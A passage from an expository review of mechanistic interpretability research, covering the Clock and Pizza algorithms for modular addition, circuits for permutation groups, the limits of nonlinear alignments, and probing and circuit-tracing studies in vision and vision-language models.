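For 3 and 5, the average is (−0.43, 0.75) and the result is (−0.32, −0.61), which points towards 243°. The closest number to that angle is 8. The circuits in trained networks are similar but more complicated.

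The Pizza fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. The average of 0 and 6 is zero and has no direction, and the same is true of 1 and 7, although the two sums differ. The formulas for the score of a possible answer c show the difference, with ω standing for the angle between neighbouring numbers:

Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

These are the scores of the correct answer for three sums that all equal 8:

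| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

For 3 + 5, a decoder that reads only angles returns 90° and 150° before the operation and 240° after it, whichever algorithm the network uses. The length of the vector distinguishes the algorithms, but this decoder ignores it.

### Telling trained networks apart

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, which gave both numbers the same weight on every input, while Model B had ordinary attention. Both learned circular encodings and solved the task, so their embeddings and accuracy were not enough to determine which algorithm each used.

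The researchers first checked whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b. They calculated the score's standard deviation over all pairs with the same difference, averaged the results across differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the score depends almost entirely on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

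"The Clock and the Pizza" also measures the gradients of the scores with respect to the embeddings of a and b, which show how the scores respond to small changes in each. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In the Clock the effects usually differ, because the network multiplies values from one embedding by values from the other. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. The high similarity in Model A is evidence against the Clock there, but it is weaker evidence for the Pizza, since any network that uses only the average would have equal gradients.

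These networks place the numbers on several circles, in different orders, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. In the most direct test, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza predicts. With three circles, it recovered to 91.4%. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it reached 100% with three circles. On the isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

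To see what determines the choice, the researchers trained many more networks with attention between the two extremes. Networks with more ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and in wider networks the switch came at a higher level of ordinary attention. Some networks fell in between and may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, so a researcher who assumed a circle would have been wrong about the encoding in most of these networks, before even considering the operation.

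Even for Model A, these tests don't explain how the MLP doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input and recording its outputs. Yip and colleagues describe such MLPs as computing a numerical integral. A simple case shows how an integral can double an angle. Suppose the average has length r and direction t, and each neuron has its own preferred direction φ and outputs

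max(0, r·cos(t − φ))

If the next layer weights each output by cos 2φ and the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, the average of the weighted outputs is approximately r·cos(2t)/(3π). Weights of sin 2φ give approximately r·sin(2t)/(3π). These two averages are the coordinates of a vector with direction 2t, although no single neuron doubles the angle.

### One algorithm or two?

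McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph, which is the same method whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue.

Their abstract algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. A network could therefore add modulo 12 by finding the sum's two remainders separately and combining them. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. This exact method doesn't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime. Instead, each circle favours a set of numbers that lie close together on it, an "approximate coset", and the answer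 is the number that all the circles favour.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in their trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. This explains why Clock and Pizza networks both use a handful of circles, but not how they get from a and b to the set of numbers that one circle favours, which is where they differ.

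Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, claim that the networks don't differ there either. They start from the earlier finding that most first-layer neurons receive an input of the form

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ)

If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons with the same ω depend only on the sum of the two vectors on the circle. This sum is twice the Pizza's average, and its possible values fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the inputs depend on both vectors separately and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, where position depends only on a + b.

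They then examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a group of neurons with the same ω, two principal components explained more than 99% of the input variance, and these components formed the Pizza's disc. In hundreds of other networks, φ and ψ tended to be similar whether attention was constant or ordinary. This is good evidence against the original Clock account, in which attention finishes adding the angles before the MLP.

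It is weaker evidence that the networks all use the same algorithm. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the gradient test on every combination of inputs and outputs, it still separated the two architectures fairly well, though not in every case. They also found a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention that responded directly to a + b, so attention seems to carry out some of the multiplication. These neurons might explain why Model B still handled nearly opposite numbers on a single circle, where the average alone would have provided little information.

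Their broader claim is that all these networks approximate the same map, from two points on circles to one point on a circle. But any network that encodes a, b and their sum on circles computes this map, so sharing it doesn't show that the networks take the same steps. Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description should include. A researcher who wants to predict which sums a network will get wrong still has to tell them apart.

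### Multiplying permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. The numbers modulo 12 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five items, called permutations, also form a group. Combining permutation b with permutation a means doing b and then a.

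Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer on these permutations. They concluded that it turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer c. The score of c is

tr(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the correct c, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2·cos(ω(a + b − c)), twice the Clock score. Chughtai and colleagues therefore regard the Clock as a special case of their algorithm.

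Mathematicians can write a group as matrices in several basic ways, called irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues found two of them in the network. The "sign" representation records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. The researchers extracted the matrices for the combined permutation from the hidden layer. The score formula for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and removing the remaining variance did not change the loss.

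In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) also trained networks on permutations of five items but inferred a different operation, which they call a coset circuit. They tested it with ablations and by swapping activity between inputs. McCracken and colleagues say that the two teams trained their networks under identical conditions, and that the coset circuits refute the claim that networks generally solve such tasks by multiplying matrices.

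For example, the 24 permutations of five items that move item 1 to position 5 form a coset. Suppose b moves item 1 to position 3, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5. The combined permutation then moves item 1 to position 5, which narrows the answer from 120 possibilities to 24. A few more facts of this kind determine the answer completely.

Decoding the matrices can't settle the dispute for these simple cosets. Each entry of a permutation matrix is one if a fact such as "b moves item 1 to position 3" is true, and zero otherwise. Apart from a constant part, these matrices contain the same information as the standard representation. A decoder that recovers the standard matrices would therefore succeed in a network that only tracks cosets.

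The scores don't distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose a coset network gives each possible answer one point for every item the answer moves to the correct position. The correct answer gets 5 points, and an answer that differs from it by one swap gets 3. The trace formula for the standard representation gives them 4 and 2. Every score is one lower, so the ranking is the same. Removing activity outside the two representations would also leave such a coset circuit intact, so that ablation doesn't favour either account.

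Individual neurons are a better test. A neuron that detects whether b belongs to one of these cosets should respond equally to all 24 permutations in that coset, whereas a neuron that reads an arbitrary mixture of matrix entries need not. A researcher could replace b with another member of the same coset and check whether the neuron's input from b stays the same.

The answer may also depend on the type of hidden unit. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the same group, using hidden units that square their inputs. These units can multiply exactly, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, while the ReLU units in the disputed networks can only approximate a product.

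Wu and colleagues (2024) later sought a common explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate coset circuits for every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations. The conjecture remains open for other groups.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

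In these disputes the researchers at least agreed on how to look for the encodings. Geiger and colleagues note that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on an alignment, which specifies the activity that corresponds to each of the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match a network to any algorithm for the task. Their theorem has five premises:

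1. It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with texts.
2. Every input produces a different activation vector at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

It follows that, under some alignment, every exchange of activity between inputs has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. Roughly, the second premise means that the activation vector determines the input, so the alignment can map the vector to the values of the algorithm's variables. When a researcher exchanges one of these values, the alignment can also map the new set of values to the algorithm's new answer. The third premise guarantees that some activation vector makes the network give that answer. The alignment therefore computes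 the answer, and the network only has to output it.

None of the premises is far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds in transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

Their experiments suggest that such alignments can also be learned. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. A flexible nonlinear alignment matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match stayed nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to solve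 the task around step 3,000.

One reply is to restrict the alignment to linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the match improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, as it should in a test of what the model has learned. The restriction doesn't rule out circles, since a circle lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate. But it is justified only if the network encodes the relevant variables in linear subspaces. If it doesn't, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even linear alignments sometimes reached a higher accuracy than the model itself.

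Testing the alignment on new inputs provides a second check. The nonlinear alignments worked on new sentences, but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An alignment that has memorised what to do with each name won't work on new ones. Researchers should therefore hold out values of the variables as well as examples. In modular addition, they would fit the alignment on sums that leave out certain numbers, then test it on sums that contain them.

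Neither reply guarantees that only one algorithm will pass such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that many algorithms can align with the same network, so passing doesn't by itself show which of them the network uses.

Researchers can agree on a simple encoding and still not know whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Suppose a researcher replaces the vector for 8, just before the network's output, with the vector for 5. The answer should change to 5 under either algorithm, so a successful replacement supports both equally. More replacements at the same site would not help. The researcher has to test earlier in the network or use inputs on which the algorithms behave differently, such as nearly opposite numbers on an isolated circle.

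Inspecting the weights can also narrow down the possibilities, because an alignment can't change the network's connections. In the integral example, evenly spread preferred directions and output weights of cos 2φ and sin 2φ are evidence of how the MLP doubles the angle. However, interpreting weights is hard even in small networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) reports that, for a network trained to judge whether two equality relations match, "looking at the network weights provides no insight" into whether it implements the proposed algorithm.

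### Computation that decoding misses

The operation may also depend on activity that the usual analyses overlook. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify two independent features of its input, one simple and linear, the other highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer read both in the same way. Yet in the layer before that, the linear feature explained more than 50% of the variance in activity and the nonlinear one only about 5%. The first few principal components separated the inputs clearly by the linear feature but hardly at all by the nonlinear one.

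A researcher who analysed only those components would miss half of what the network does. Comparing networks by their activity can be just as misleading. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence that two networks perform the same operations. In the Clock network, the 1% of the variance that the disc doesn't explain could also still affect the network's answers.

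Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and when the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. It also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can find out whether two bits p and q differ with either of these pairs of hidden units:

| p, q | "only p" and "only q" | "at least one" and "both" |
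|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either pair is enough to give the right answer. But the first pair is the same for two zeros as for two ones, and the second is the same whichever bit is the one. So no decoder can fully convert either pair into the other, even though the networks compute the same function.

Interventions alone don't remove this bias, because researchers usually choose what to change using the same analyses that favour easy features. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause of the output. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible. If the features found so far don't explain some part of that behaviour, the analysis has missed something.

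Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted. In a simplified version for addition modulo 12, someone adds a secret random number to each input. For example, they add 7 to 3 and 9 to 5, which gives 10 and 2. A computer that receives only these two results adds them and gets 0. The secret numbers add up to 4, and subtracting 4 from 0 gives 8, the correct answer. If the secret numbers change at random every time, the computer can't learn anything about 3 and 5 from 10 and 2.

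Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, and therefore any computation built from them. Every intermediate result exists in encrypted form, but a decoder without the key can't easily read it. So a network could in principle carry out an orderly series of steps even if no simple decoder recovers any of them.

The usual reply is that computing on encrypted data would be very inefficient. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and artificial networks towards simpler encodings. Full encryption is therefore an unlikely explanation when a probe fails. But the inefficiency argument hardly applies to milder cases such as the hard feature, which the network used reliably even though it accounted for only about 5% of the variance.

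## What has been traced in vision models

Researchers can list the variables in an arithmetic problem before they examine the network, but the variables in a photograph are harder to identify. No formula defines an object, and a network may divide a scene into parts that have no name. Work on image networks has therefore gone furthest with variables that researchers can control when they draw an image, such as the orientation of a curve or the colour of a simple shape.

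### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, and the responses to one grid at all positions form a channel. The researchers found a family of channels that each respond most to curves of one orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. The preferred orientations cover the full circle, so a curve's orientation determines which of these channels are active and how strongly.

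They then read the operation from the weights that connect these channels to line detectors in earlier layers. A simplified version shows the principle. An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. Suppose a unit adds one point for each segment that has the slope of an arch at that place, subtracts one point for the opposite slope, and ignores everything else:

| Left, middle, right | Shape | Sum |
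|---|---|---|
| Rising, flat, falling | Arch | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Flat, flat, flat | Straight line | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Falling, flat, rising | Bowl | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 |

With a threshold of 2, the unit responds only to the arch. Rotating the whole grid of weights by 90° gives a detector for a curve that bulges to the side. The learned weights followed a similar scheme, and the weights for different orientations were roughly rotated copies of each other. To test this, the researchers set weights by hand according to the scheme, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

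Decoding had only a supporting role here. Once the researchers knew that the channels encode orientation, they knew what the weights had to compute, and they learned how by reading the weights. This worked because single channels had a clear meaning. In vision transformers, researchers have mostly looked for variables spread over many units, using probes and patching.

### Judging whether two objects are the same

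A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained these networks to compare simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The first task shows two objects, and the answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. The second shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, so the network must judge each pair and then compare the judgements. The researchers placed each object exactly within one or four patches, so they knew which tokens held it.

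CLIP and DINOv2 had already been trained on large image collections. CLIP had learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 had learned, without labels, to give similar outputs for different views of the same image. After further training, each network answered at least 97% of new examples correctly in both tasks.

In CLIP's early layers, patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked later, at layer 6 in the first task and layer 5 in the second. In the second task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. Lepori and colleagues call the early phase a perceptual stage and the later phase a relational stage.

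Attention shows where information could flow but not what it contains, so distributed alignment search was used to look for shape and colour. In the early layers, the two properties occupied separate subspaces. Replacing the colour of one object with a colour from another image could turn a "different" pair into a "same" pair without affecting the shape. From layer 5 onwards, such swaps worked no better than chance.

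To find out whether the network had merely memorised its 16 colours and shapes, the researchers inserted new vectors into these subspaces. If they gave both objects the same new vector, the network should answer "same", and if they gave them two different ones, "different". This worked best with sums of two familiar vectors and somewhat less well with blends of two. It had limited success with vectors sampled from the typical range of each dimension, and none with random vectors. A pure test of equality would accept any two vectors, so the comparison is only partly abstract. (Random vectors are also unlike any activity from training, and may simply have disrupted the network.)

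In the second task, a linear probe for whether a pair matched reached its highest accuracy around layer 5 and stayed about as accurate in deeper layers. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair reliably made the network treat the pair as different, but only at layer 5. The same edit mostly failed in deeper layers, even though the probe still worked there. Adding the "different" direction to a pair that already differed, or the "same" direction to a pair that already matched, had little effect at any layer.

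The relation could therefore still be decoded from the object tokens after the network had stopped using it there. After layer 6, object patches attended mainly to the background, which leads Lepori and colleagues to suggest that processing moved to background patches.

These interventions are evidence that the network first represents each object's properties, then judges each pair, then compares the judgements. They don't show how it judges a pair. The proposed algorithm compares shape with shape and colour with colour, and answers "same" if both match. A network that measured the overall similarity of the two object vectors and applied a strict threshold would respond to every colour or shape swap as the proposed algorithm does. Lepori and colleagues leave the roles of individual attention heads and MLPs to future research.

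Not every network had two stages. One trained from scratch on the first task had almost no heads that attended within objects. The researchers tried to repair such networks with two extra training goals. The first rewarded separate encodings of shape and colour, and the second rewarded attention within objects in early layers and between them later. The last column gives accuracy on combinations of shape and colour that never occurred in training:

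| Task | Extra training goal | Test accuracy | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate encodings | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate encodings | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

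Either goal alone was enough for the simpler task, but the harder task required both. This is good evidence that the two stages help a network solve the tasks, and therefore that a failure can arise at either stage. It is weaker evidence about how CLIP solves them, because CLIP may have learned a different procedure from the one the researchers imposed.

### Whether two patches belong to one object

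In these tasks, the researchers knew where each object was. In a photograph, the network has to group the patches itself. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a probe can recover this grouping. Their variable, which they call IsSameObject, applies to two patches at once. The best probe projected the two patch vectors x and y into a space with fewer dimensions and compared them there:

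score = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

W₁ and W₂ are the projections, which differ only in the signs of some rows, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. The probe reached 84.2% on a network trained on image labels and 82.9% on CLIP. It reached only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, so the architecture alone does not produce a strong signal.

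A linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the scores, did much worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the relation in quadratic form, like the products of queries and keys in attention. But a weighted sum can't compute whether two things match, just as it can't compute whether two bits differ. If patches of one object hold 1 and patches of another hold −1, multiplying two patches' values gives 1 when they belong to the same object and −1 when they don't. The linear probe's poor result therefore reflects the question being tested more than how the network encodes the answer.

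Because the probe makes the comparison, its high accuracy shows that the patch vectors contain enough information to tell whether two patches belong to the same object, but the network itself may never compare them. To check, Li and colleagues correlated the probe's scores with attention weights and found correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle layers. They interpret this as evidence that the network uses the signal to direct attention. The correlations could also arise because patches that are close together or look alike tend both to attend to each other and to belong to the same object.

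The interventions provide stronger evidence. At layer 18, the researchers took the part of each patch vector that the probe reads and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image, then retrained the output stage that divides the image into regions. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for object classes and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. When they instead gave every patch the average vector of its true object, the overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

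So activity in this subspace affects the result, but the shuffling would also have moved any other information stored there, such as the patch's position or class. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their clean division into object features and binding information is a simplification, and that they have not shown a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

Whether the variable deserves its name is also in doubt. Li and colleagues tested an image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe mostly grouped patches by individual object, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the cars as one. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined this more systematically. He measured how often probes group two patches of the same object at a distance d, and described the result with the formula

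P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where λ sets how quickly the probability falls and c is the level it approaches. On one collection of photographs, the probability for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, fell from 0.69 for neighbouring patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe and at every object size. Its steepness depended on the probe, so Singal does not treat λ as a fixed property of the network.

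He points out that some decline is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The decline still affects what we can say the probe decodes. Accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest, which contain more distant pairs. A probe that scores well on randomly chosen pairs may therefore fail to group all the patches of a large object together.

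The probes also confused separate objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than objects of different classes. The gap remained when Singal matched the pairs for distance or size. Measuring the similarity of the patch vectors gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the probes' larger gap. He concludes that the signal combines local coherence with a weaker component for class. The probes also grouped parts with their wholes, such as a handle with its mug, about as readily as they grouped two patches of the whole. That is reasonable for binding, but the probes therefore can't show whether the network also represents the handle as a separate object.

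### Decomposing contributions instead of activity

A probe starts from what a unit's activity says about the input. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, start from what the unit does to the output. A simple measure of a unit's contribution is its activation h multiplied by the gradient of the output y:

contribution = h · ∂y/∂h

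A unit with an activation of 5 contributes nothing to the output if the gradient is 0, and −10 if the gradient is −2. In many image networks activations are never negative, so a strong activation alone doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the output.

Their method, CODEC, has five steps:

1. Choose a single number to explain, normally the score of the class that the network considers most likely.
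2. Calculate every hidden unit's contribution to that number for each image. Melander and colleagues mainly use integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank baseline to the actual image. The contributions then add up to the change in the score.
3. Add up the contributions at all positions in a channel, which gives one value per channel and image.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on these values. Each of its features, which they call modes, is a group of channels that tend to push the output together.
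5. Trace a mode back to the pixels that influenced the output through its channels.

Researchers applied the method to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was. In early layers, channels that strongly supported the output at some positions tended to oppose it strongly at others. This tendency weakened in deeper layers. For violins, two modes from a middle layer picked out recognisable parts of the images, including shiny wood and hands.

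Contribution modes also matched single classes more closely than activity modes did. This is partly because the gradient in step 2 depends on which class the network predicts, so even a unit with the same activity on every image can have contributions that differ by class. The removal experiments are a better test. Melander and colleagues used the two modes most closely related to the class "black widow" to select the most important 2% of channels, then removed them. The network lost most of its ability to recognise black widows, but its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Across classes, removing channels chosen by contribution was more effective than removing channels chosen by activity.

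The clearest evidence that activity is a poor guide to a channel's effect comes from ViT-B, a vision transformer. In its residual stream, activity modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did, but removing the channels identified by contribution modes damaged the intended class more selectively. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels identified by activity modes hurt other classes more than the intended one. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of this activity represents a class while suppressing it.

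Contributions can mislead too. Suppose an output equals h₁ + h₂ but cannot exceed 1, and both units have an activation of 1. Integrated gradients, taken from zero activity, assign each unit a contribution of 0.5. Yet removing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. The gradient at the actual activations is 0, so the simpler formula assigns both units a contribution of 0. Contributions therefore divide up the output, but establishing the units' causal effects still requires removing or changing them.

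The researchers also applied CODEC to a three-layer network that predicts how ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, respond to natural scenes. Earlier work had shown that the model's hidden units resemble real retinal cells whose recordings were not used to fit it. This time the researchers used CODEC to explain a measure of how unusual the whole population's response was. The modes sorted the ganglion cells into the same three groups whether the researchers used the first or second layer. When several modes drove a cell at once, the pattern of light it was most sensitive to changed with the combination. Melander and colleagues offer these results about the model as hypotheses for experiments on real retinas.

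CODEC addresses the use assumption directly, because it selects units by their influence on the output, but it doesn't identify an operation on a variable. For example, if a mode contributes to "violin" through shiny wood, the researcher learns that the wood influenced the output, but not how the network recognised it.

### Circuits in a model that reads images and text

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to follow whole chains of features from an image to a word in Google's Gemma-3-4B. In this model, a vision encoder turns an image into 256 tokens, and a 34-layer language model processes them together with the text.

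For each MLP in the language model they trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the MLP's output instead of rebuilding its input. At most 48 features are active at a time. The researchers replaced the MLPs with these transcoders and then, for one image and prompt, held the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. With those fixed, the influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

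influence = (activation of s) × (effect of one unit of s on t)

They calculated these influences for all active features, discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The result is a graph of possible steps from image to answer. Where the transcoders approximated an MLP poorly, the graph contains a separate node for the error.

For a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", the graph led from a general planet feature to more specific ones, and finally to a feature that combined the word with the planet's appearance. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, later features and the answer changed to Earth. This is the same kind of evidence as changing the capital in the model's answer by swapping a flag's country. It supports the claim that the model uses the planet's identity, although the researchers ran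 the experiment on the version with transcoders. The graph also contained visual features for space shuttles, although the picture showed none.

Yang and colleagues' attempt to trace addition was less conclusive. Given an image of a sum such as 1 + 2, the model had features for the visible digits in early layers and visual features for "3" in middle layers. They suggest that the model does part of the addition with visual features. But they also found a group of non-visual features that respond to mathematical operations, and suggest that these carry out the sum. They say that in such tasks it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a computation from those that represent its result. For example, a "3" feature could appear after another part of the model had already done the addition.

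They also examined an error in which the model answered "five" when shown a hand with six fingers. The graph contained a direct route from the image to the answer through a visual feature for a hand that was linked with the number five. They found no feature for six objects, even though other images had activated features for groups of three. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting the fingers.

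It isn't clear where the sixth finger was lost. Yang and colleagues mapped the vision encoder's attention but did not break the encoder into features, and they say these maps sometimes fail to show the relevant part of the image. They suspect that the encoder passed on too little information about the extra finger. A probe for the number of fingers, trained on the 256 image tokens, could test this. If the probe gave correct counts for hands it wasn't trained on, that would mean the information reached the language model but the model did not use it.

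### Rotating a viewpoint described in text

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) decoded a spatial variable step by step. Their task uses only text to describe a person who turns around in a room, but some of the models they tested had been trained on images as well as text.

In one example, a person first faces a plate. They turn left by 90° and see a faucet, then right by 180° and see a wardrobe. After a full turn to the left, they see the wardrobe again. They then turn left by 90° and face the plate again. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on both images and text, answered "unknown", which is correct only for directions the person has not yet faced. Humans solved every problem, and this model solved 48.7%.

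If the orientation before turn t is oₜ₋₁ and the turn is θₜ, the new orientation is

oₜ = (oₜ₋₁ ± θₜ) mod 360

with a plus for right and a minus for left. All turns are multiples of 90°, so the task requires addition modulo 4, followed by recalling which object lies in that direction.

The researchers fitted linear probes at the end of every turn. In most layers, the probes decoded direction and angle with more than 99% accuracy, which is unsurprising because both are written in the prompt. Orientation was much harder to decode, and the probes did not reach high accuracy in any layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on orientation rose up to layer 20 and fell from layer 21 to 28.

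Orientation is the more informative target because the model has to work it out. Turning right by 90° leads to the same orientation as turning left by 270° and the opposite orientation from turning left by 90°, so even after a single turn, a linear probe can't decode orientation by adding evidence from separate encodings of direction and angle. A nonlinear probe could combine the two itself, so the linear probes' results are safer evidence that the model had begun to combine them. The nonlinear probes scored higher, with the same rise and fall across layers.

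To see what happened in the later layers, the researchers reversed the direction of the last turn and recorded the model's activity. They inserted this activity into the original run, one attention head at a time, while holding the other heads and the MLPs at their original values. A few heads in layers 21 to 28 had a clear effect on the answer. One attended to all the possible answers, two attended to the answer the model chose, and a fourth attended to the word "unknown". Removing the fourth reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.8% to 40.7%.

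Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first works out the orientation and then fails to connect it with the right object. But if the probes can't decode the orientation reliably at any layer, the model may often lack the correct orientation in the first place. The head experiments don't separate these two failures, because reversing the last turn changes both the orientation and everything that follows from it. They also don't test whether the late heads read the orientation that the probes decode.

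A patching test could check whether the model uses its encoding of orientation. A researcher would replace only that encoding at layer 20 with the encoding for another direction the person had already faced. If the model uses this information, its answer should change to the object in that direction. The test would still not show whether the model adds each turn to a stored orientation or works out the final orientation from the full list of turns.

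Training only the model's 32 most influential heads on similar problems raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 78.7%. Training the whole model raised it to 96.3% but damaged its general abilities. Changing these heads can therefore help, but the trained heads may have learned a new procedure.

They also report that training on images helps with this text-only task. In several pairs of related models, including one pair at seven billion parameters, the model trained on images did better. But at 32 billion, Qwen2.5 reached 72.8% while its counterpart trained on images reached 59.8%, so the advantage isn't consistent.

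### Which operations have been identified

Of these studies, only the work on curves describes an operation in enough detail to rebuild it. For same-or-different judgements, interventions have identified the inputs to the comparison, its result and the order of the main steps, but not how the comparison itself works. The Mars experiment shows that a visual identity affects the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at that identity.

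The work on object binding locates an encoding, but researchers still dispute exactly which variable it represents. In the rotation task, researchers can decode the turns and, less reliably, the resulting orientation, but they have not shown how the model computes that orientation or that the model uses it. CODEC finds groups of units that drive the output but does not identify which variable they transform.

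## Whether one decoder works across layers and time steps

The stability assumption is easiest to test on a task whose intermediate values the researcher can calculate, such as a simulation that advances one step at a time.

### Decoding boards in the Game of Life

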